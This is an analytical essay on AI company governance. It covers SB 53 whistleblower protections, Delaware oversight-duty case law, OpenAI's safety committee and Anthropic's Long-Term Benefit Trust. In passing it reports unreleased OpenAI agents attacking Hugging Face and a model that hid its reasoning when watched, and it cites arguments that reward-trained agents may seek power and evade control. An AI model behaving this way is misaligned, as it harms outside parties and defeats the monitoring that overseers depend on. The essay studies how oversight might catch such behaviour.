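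The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists METR among four organizations that will assess its models from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. This partly meets the researchers' request for clear rules about working with outside groups.

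OpenAI had earlier faced a similar accusation from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024. According to his account, which thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about weak security at the company and shared it with some directors, which annoyed management. He said OpenAI later dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, his warning reached directors only because he went around his managers.

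### Leaving or staying

Other people left by choice. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

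An employee who resigns can raise a warning without going through any manager. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned. A resignation also deprives the company of skills and of the credibility it gains by employing respected safety researchers. Sometimes it changes policy, as when Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped end the company's use of those agreements.

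But people who leave are no longer there to notice the next problem. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, which removes the people most likely to complain. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left and the company then dissolved the team they had led, which studied how to control AI far more capable than humans. Robinson may be especially hard to replace, because the person who compiles safety reports sees evidence from many teams and knows what the published version leaves out.

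Hirschman also thought the possibility of leaving could make complaints more effective, since managers have to take a valued employee's threat to resign seriously. General advice to leave or stay therefore seems less useful than asking whether a particular person's warnings still reach anyone with power. People who stay can also speak publicly about risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly given a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is more than 10 percent, though he judges current models low-risk.

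### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who stay if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, to their own managers or to colleagues with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use contracts to prevent such reports.

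The law also creates a route to the board. Large frontier developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This prevents some of the warnings from being lost when executives choose what to pass on. But a lot can happen at an AI developer in a quarter. If someone at OpenAI had used the channel on May 26, the directors might still not have heard the warning before the attack in July.

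Employees who report dangers that break no law have only partial protection. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An employee who saw the agents' message board in late May could have argued that it pointed toward such a catastrophe, but relying on that argument would have been a personal risk. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can report a breach of the framework as a breach of the law. If the framework is vague, employees have less to report this way.

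SB 53 also excludes contractors and people whose jobs do not involve safety, including many of the engineers who run servers and may be the first to see something odd. The law does not list METR as a permitted recipient, so it would probably not have protected Korbak's communications with METR. Disclosures to journalists are probably unprotected for the same reason.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would cover employees and contractors in any role, and would protect reports made inside the company, to federal authorities or to Congress. They could report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number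 of deaths, so it would suit early warnings better than SB 53. But an employee would still need evidence of a specific danger, which the first signs often do not provide. The bill also would not protect employees who take concerns to an outside evaluator.

Both measures give employees a remedy if a company punishes them for a warning, but neither requires the directors who receive the warning to do anything about it.

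## What must directors do when they learn of a danger?

Company law imposes an obligation on directors that the whistleblower laws do not. Directors of Delaware companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, owe the company a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and they must not knowingly ignore the reports they receive. The duty does not require them to reach the right decision, so a director who hears that a model has escaped its test environment, demands an explanation and accepts a poor one has probably met it.

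### How the duty developed

In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause to suspect wrongdoing need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to look for it. The modern duty dates from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). In that ruling on a settlement, William Allen, who headed the state's main business court, the Court of Chancery, read the 1963 decision narrowly.

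Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders wanted the directors to repay the money. Allen concluded that directors must try to ensure that important information reaches them in time, even when nothing looks wrong. But Caremark's directors had done so. The company had an internal audit plan, an ethics hotline and contract rules that lawyers regularly updated, and its outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls. Allen called the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement that made only modest changes to how the company supervised its staff.

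Allen wrote that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make directors liable for wrongdoing they did not know about. He admitted that this standard was high, but argued that qualified people might otherwise refuse to join boards.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that paid $50 million because employees had broken rules against money laundering. It held that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. The bank's directors had put considerable resources into compliance, so the suit failed. The court also warned against judging directors by hindsight, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*.

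In both situations, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough. Delaware lets companies write charters that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies do, but no charter can excuse bad faith.

### Ice cream and airplanes

For years after *Stone*, such suits almost always failed. One that survived concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that killed three people in 2015. According to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the company's managers knew that inspectors had repeatedly found faults at its plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. They also knew that tests for listeria had come back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

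The directors heard almost none of this. They had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. In 2014 their minutes mentioned the subject once, when an executive told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products.

The directors argued in their defense that the government inspected the plants, staff had safety manuals, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, replied that this did not amount to a system for telling directors about food safety. Safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell essentially made one product. The court could infer bad faith because the board had made no effort to stay informed.

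Boeing's board had a similar gap when a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and directors did not discuss it regularly. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue both kinds of claim: that the directors had set up no safety oversight before the first crash, and that they had ignored warnings between the two crashes. The judge thought it reasonable to infer, partly from the directors' own words, that they knew their response to the first crash was inadequate.

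Neither ruling found directors liable, because at that stage a judge assumes the shareholders' allegations are true and decides only whether the suit can continue. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, and the company created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors.

That committee later helped defeat a second suit. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and their complaint listed 95 pages of reports that they said should have alarmed the board. Zurn (2026), the same judge as in 2021, dismissed the case in August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a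 red flag, then nothing is." Most of the reports described general manufacturing problems that managers were already working on.

The reforms Boeing adopted after the crashes protected its directors but did not prevent the next accident. After that accident, federal inspectors identified 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules at Boeing and its supplier. A court can require directors to pay attention, but it does not check whether this made the product safer.

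### A board that hears only about releases

Suppose the directors of an AI developer receive a short summary before each release but hear nothing about incidents in training. Staff record several warning signs in one model, but nobody tells the board. The model later causes a disaster, and shareholders sue.

The shareholders would argue that some of the worst dangers arise before release, so the directors had no system for the risk that mattered most. The directors would answer that they received regular reports, and that the shareholders are really objecting to the quality of those reports, which courts do not review. The directors would probably win if the reports covered safety in some depth, and lose if the reports mostly covered performance and launch plans.

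| Fact | Likely effect on the suit | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No committee or regular agenda item covers dangers in training | Helps the shareholders | Blue Bell's board had neither for food safety |
| Managers pass on good test results and keep back bad ones | Helps the shareholders, if the board never required reports | Blue Bell's board heard about the audit but not the listeria |
| Directors learn that a model escaped its test environment and do nothing to find out why | Helps the shareholders | Boeing's response to the Lion Air crash |
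| A committee regularly reviews training incidents but misses the important one | Helps the directors | Boeing before the door plug accident |
| Directors order a repair, and it fails | Helps the directors | Boeing's long effort to correct false manufacturing records |

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, so shareholders would struggle to show that its board had no system for overseeing safety. A suit over the Hugging Face attack would depend on when the committee learned of the agents' behavior and what it did next.

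Executives may be easier to hold liable than directors because warnings reach them first. Delaware courts have held since 2023 that officers also owe a duty of oversight, and the second Boeing suit named thirteen of them. An executive who knew that tests were running without proper monitoring and kept this from the board would have trouble claiming ignorance. But officers are entitled to the same presumption of good faith as directors.

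Shareholders would also have to prove that better oversight would have prevented the loss. At the first Boeing settlement hearing, transcribed in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, conceded that this had been a serious weakness in their case. It would have been very difficult to show that a safety committee could have acted early enough to stop Boeing from building a defective plane. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger, because by then grounding the fleet was an obvious option. An AI board that has heard of one serious incident is in a similar position.

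### Limits of the duty

Judges enforce the duty most readily when a company has broken the law. They leave decisions about business risk, such as how fast to build planes, to directors. Zurn allowed that a warning can also count if it shows that the company is heading for a disaster, but she cited an earlier decision in which the court observed that no Delaware court had imposed liability for failing to monitor business risk alone.

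This is a serious limit for AI, because a model breaks no law by hiding its goals from its developer. SB 53 narrows the gap, because directors who learn that staff skipped a test promised in the safety framework have learned of a possible legal violation.

Lawsuits also come late. Zurn's decision came more than two and a half years after the door plug accident. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so damages depend on what the company lost and go to the company. If a dangerous model harms strangers and the developer doesn't have to pay for the harm, they can recover little for it.

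Shareholders may not want caution. Boeing's shareholders sued after the 737 MAX had cost the company more than $20 billion. But if an AI developer releases a risky model and suffers no consequences, its investors make money, and a board that delays the release may disappoint them.

Directors are also unlikely to pay out of their own pockets. Boeing's directors and officers had $550 million of insurance, and Friedlander told the court that insisting on personal payments would have ruled out a settlement funded by the insurers. Directors may worry more about reading their own emails in a complaint.

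Shareholders are now less likely to obtain those emails. Before suing, they usually demand company records, and in March 2025 Delaware narrowed what they can demand. They can still get board minutes and materials that directors received in connection with their decisions. To get much else, they generally have to show a compelling need and prove that the particular records are essential. Minutes could show that an AI board never discussed incidents in training, but not what managers knew about them. At Blue Bell, government inspection reports helped show what managers knew. AI developers have no equivalent inspector, so shareholders would depend on leaks, whistleblowers or what the company chose to publish.

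### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

This protects a board whether it gives up revenue for safety or considers the danger and releases the model anyway. OpenAI's directors have less freedom on paper, because they may consider only the company's mission when they decide safety issues.

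The balancing duty is also hard to enforce. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over it. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that would have been $10 billion of stock. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each owned far more, but ordinary employees with shares did not. The people the duty is supposed to benefit cannot sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have influence over OpenAI largely because a nonprofit foundation controls it, and Anthropic has no such parent.

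A stock market listing would make it much easier to sue directors for failing to strike the right balance. Shareholders of a listed company need to own only 2 percent of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and an ordinary pension fund could easily hold $2 million. Anthropic's share structure gives outside investors few votes, but their right to sue depends on how much stock they own. They might still gain little by winning. Damages are unlikely because, unless the charter provides otherwise, Delaware does not treat this failure as bad faith when directors had no conflict of interest. A suit over failed oversight has no minimum ownership requirement and would be more practical for most shareholders.

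### Would directors rather not know?

If directors are liable for ignoring warnings, they may prefer not to receive any. An AI developer's board might ask managers to resolve safety disputes among themselves and report only the result.

The Blue Bell ruling is the main reply to this objection, because it made having no reporting system a ground for liability. Lawyers have since advised boards to collect more information. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm that advises companies, concluded from the first Boeing ruling that boards should monitor critical safety risks and document that they do so. After the second, Nelles, Traps and colleagues recommended clear routes for passing problems up to the board and records of how directors followed up (*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). Their firm represented Boeing and the defendants, so they had reason to stress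 the value of the board's paperwork, but the ruling supports them, because Zurn refused to let shareholders use thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

The objection is stronger when reports are vague than when there are none. Boeing's directors knew that federal regulators had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of corrective action. Zurn held that these were not adequate warnings about missing records of removed parts, because the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the letters were about. A board could exploit this by requiring frequent reports and never asking for details. Doing so deliberately would be bad faith, but very hard for shareholders to prove.

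A fixed reporting rule would reduce the temptation, because managers would have less freedom to decide what directors hear. Boeing's directors are meant to receive safety reports on significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's safety committee could have learned of the June 27 alert about 13 days before agents first broke into Hugging Face, if someone had recognized the incident as significant.

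## Can OpenAI's safety committee change the company's course?

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) six months later.

### The removal of Sam Altman

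Formally, the directors were in a strong position. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so they answered to no shareholders, and they needed only a majority vote to remove Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

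Employees and investors had more practical power than the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. They wrote that the board was incapable of overseeing the company and had never given written evidence for its allegations. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in Altman's removal. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

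Toner gave fuller reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. According to her, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said they acted in secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Altman disputes her account.

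The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024, when it also restored Altman's seat on the board. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had removed Altman without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

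This account separates trust from safety more neatly than Toner's does. Directors can't oversee safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them about it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the evidence the firm collected.

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they needed other people to accept the decision, and they had not won over senior staff or Microsoft beforehand. Some of their evidence was hard to publish because it came from executives who had confided in them, and employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a one-sentence accusation. A safety committee could face a similar problem, because its evidence for delaying a model might include details of how to misuse the model or break into the company, which would be dangerous to publish.

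### How the committee became independent

The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of the teams whose work it was supposed to examine. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee later that summer, while Altman was still a member.

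That September, Kolter became chair of the committee, and Altman, Taylor and the employees left it. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) explains that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee would also approve the company's safety framework and could delay a release "along with the full board". That phrase left it unclear whether the committee's four members could hold back a model that the rest of the board wanted to release.

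The attorneys general of California and Delaware removed most of this doubt a year later. OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and after pressure from her and California's Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms on which Jennings dropped any objection. One is that the committee may require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

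Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...* (O'Brien, 2025). But they made those powers harder to take away, because OpenAI must now notify California before making any material change to them.

### What the agreements require

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) also calls for a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

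The most unusual term requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

Suppose that delaying a model for a month would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales but give staff time to fix a weakness in its monitoring. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count those sales as a loss to investors, but they could argue that a release serves the mission because the money would pay for safety research, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise win the customers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic profess much the same mission, as Lévesque (2026) shows in *Public Good or Private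 Gain?*, and a mission that broad can support a release as easily as a delay. The rule against considering investors' losses probably affects directors' stated reasons more than their decisions, though a director who wants a delay can cite it against colleagues who talk about revenue.

Several of the terms are weaker for early dangers than they first appear.

| What the agreements provide | What they leave open |
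|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Which issues count, since OpenAI has published no definition |
| The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release | Whether it can stop a training run or an internal test, which the text does not mention |
| The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives its directors' safety information | How soon managers must tell those directors about an incident |
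| The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Whether the Foundation asks for any |
| California receives notice before OpenAI changes the committee's authority | Whether it hears before the Foundation replaces the committee's members |

The second row matters most for dangers that are not yet public. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The committee's wider authority covers "model development" as well as deployment, and seems to have allowed it to require better monitoring or a pause in the tests. Nothing public shows that the committee has ever used its authority this way.

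### Who can enforce the terms

California and OpenAI are the only parties to their agreement, which gives employees and members of the public no right to enforce it. Either party can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has a separate basis for acting, because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *November update* quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

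An attorney general would struggle to prove that directors broke the mission-only rule, because the rule concerns what they had in mind. Minutes and emails might show that they discussed revenue, but careful directors would put little of that in writing.

The agreement also gives California less help with safety than with corporate transactions. Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change of control, for example, but not a decision to release a model. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The agreement does not require meetings with the SSC.

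Even so, the committee could show its evidence in confidence to the attorneys general, who are powerful outsiders of a kind the 2023 board lacked. If executives defied an order to delay a model, the committee could take the matter to Bonta's office without publishing the details. The committee could also act without dismissing anyone, and employees are less likely to threaten mass resignation over a late product than over the loss of a popular chief executive. A long delay could still cost employees a lot of money, particularly around a stock market listing.

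Bonta's office announced in early September 2026 that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements. The investigation may soon test California's side of the arrangement and could establish what the committee knew, though its findings may not become public for some time.

### Has the committee used its power?

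In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter answered under oath in May 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman and the company. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for more data before its final review on many other occasions, which had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back.

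This is the best evidence that the committee can change what OpenAI does, and it makes Weissman's criticism look too strong. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, since managers who expect hard questions have a reason to run more tests beforehand. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. A two-day delay while staff finish a report would show much less influence than a three-month delay while they rebuild a model's safeguards. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because executives may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may never have asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

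All the delays Kolter described involved models nearing release, when staff prepare evidence for the committee and expect a decision. Incidents in training and internal testing do not happen on a schedule.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, eight days after publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The release was probably a harder test of the safety committee than either formal delay. US Senator Blumenthal, who has proposed mandatory evaluations of advanced AI, pointed out in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had described Astra as "less monitorable" (Blumenthal, 2026). The model had also shown signs of hiding its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched.

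The committee had the authority to stop Astra's release. It may have had good reasons not to, or may have insisted on safeguards first. OpenAI had earlier paused some of Astra's training and testing as the model approached a critical level of hacking ability, but whether the committee asked for the pause is not public. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the recent incidents.

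Blumenthal also asked when the committee had learned of the agents' behavior and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Kolter's testimony partly answers the second question for the period up to May, but the first is still unanswered.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation oversees the company, most of its directors are overseeing a board they belong to. The agreements address this partly through annual training on the duties directors owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

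Directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early and can carry out a safety decision without first persuading a second group. The 2023 board was more distant from the business, and this did not help it win. But the overlap makes it less likely that anyone will press unwelcome questions, and pressing them is the committee's main job when it has only partial information.

Some directors also have financial ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. Drawing on documents from the Musk lawsuit, *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and D'Angelo held shares. D'Angelo was on the SSC when it became independent. Suppliers of computing power tend to gain when AI developers expand faster, so their shareholders are not ideal judges of whether a developer should slow down. The contract and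 shareholdings do not show that a financial interest influenced any safety decision. Directors David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

The Foundation has its own financial interest because it funds its charitable work from its stake in the company, which was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. A delay that lowered the company's value would leave less money for medical research and other grants. Even a director who sits only on the Foundation's board might feel this pressure, although the mission-only rule is meant to exclude it.

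The committee's lack of staff would be easier to fix. Not For Private Gain noted in September that the Foundation had already hired people for grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's safety committee can overrule the company.

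The agreements don't prevent the Foundation from hiring investigators. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Two or three full-time staff could read incident reports every week and speak to the engineers who wrote them, which part-time directors would find difficult. The early signs of the Hugging Face attack were in records of this kind. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who later helped write Not For Private Gain's review, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

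### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano helped develop the standard method of training AI models from human feedback. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

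Few AI company directors have been as openly worried about their company's products as Christiano (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He thinks AI may soon be able to do AI research without human help. Each improvement could then speed up the next, and within six months the field might advance more than it has in nearly a decade.

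He also argues that developers train agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He sees recent incidents as evidence that this danger is more than theoretical.

Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion", for instance by strengthening its safeguards, slowing development when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

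Some people in AI safety thought Christiano should not have joined the board. In a LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a commenter with past ties to OpenAI argued that affiliation with the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, "to behave in low-integrity ways". The commenter expected the appointment to stop Christiano from speaking honestly about AI companies. This is a real drawback, because a director must keep many things confidential, and a well-known critic lends the company credibility by joining it. In his statement on the day he joined, Christiano was blunt about the industry but said little about OpenAI's own conduct.

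In return, the committee gains someone who can recognize a weak technical argument and would probably ask about training incidents as well as releases, but he has only one vote. Christiano himself wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can conclude little from his appointment until the committee does something they can see.

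Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI keep a promise to the attorneys general. Delaware's terms required that, by late October 2026, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board, and Christiano joined Kolter as the second. California's text refers to a "current" director, which might have meant that someone already on both boards should leave the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless accepts that Christiano's appointment met the minimum requirement. Adding a new director left the number of people on both boards unchanged.

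### The missing annual report

OpenAI also promised to publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. It completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report seemed to be due by the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The agreement sets no date for the first report, which may let the company argue that it is not late.

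Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how managers told the SSC about incidents and when the committee had used its powers. OpenAI could answer both questions without revealing how its models work. The coalition also wanted to know what counts as a safety decision. For example, it is unclear whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

The coalition's question about a stock market listing is more urgent because OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The company has not confirmed that the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds its special stock, and its own board decides whether to give up that stock. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

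## Do Anthropic's trust and founder-controlled boards offer a stronger check?

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The investors who bought those shares have almost no say in who runs the company, because a trust whose members hold no Anthropic stock chooses most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control nearly everything else that shareholders vote on.

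### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that directors of a public benefit corporation still have more reason to please investors than the public, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. It therefore made the trust a new kind of shareholder that would hold directors to the company's public purpose.

The trust owns a single Class T share, which has no financial value. The share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators on October 26. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a board of five, on which the trust would elect one director at first and eventually three, but by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust was entitled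 to fill four.

The trust has five trustee seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, but trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Shah is the only original trustee who remains. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

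None of the current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The directors it has chosen aren't known mainly for AI safety either. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former White House official. Trustees and directors with these backgrounds may be good at telling whether an executive is being candid, but they are less able to judge whether a strange result in a training run is dangerous than OpenAI's safety committee, which includes Zico Kolter and Christiano.

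Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter as it stood before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Both concern who controls the company or its models. A model that misbehaves in an internal test would not obviously trigger either notice, so the trustees would have to hear about it from executives or the directors they appointed.

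### How the trust can be changed or ended

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust by agreement with the board or the other shareholders. Anthropic also included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. Anthropic described the arrangement as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes in it.

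When loops examined the charter in early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The charter required the trust's consent to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock, so loops inferred that any way to bypass the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The October filing shifted attention from investors to founders and staff. The trust's share has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Non-founder employees receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that this stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

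### The founders' share

The founders hold their power through another single share, Class F, which belongs to a company the seven of them own. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that percentage. Anthropic warns investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders decide. Investors have also lost the board seat Anthropic created for them in 2023, because the trust and the founders now elect all the directors.

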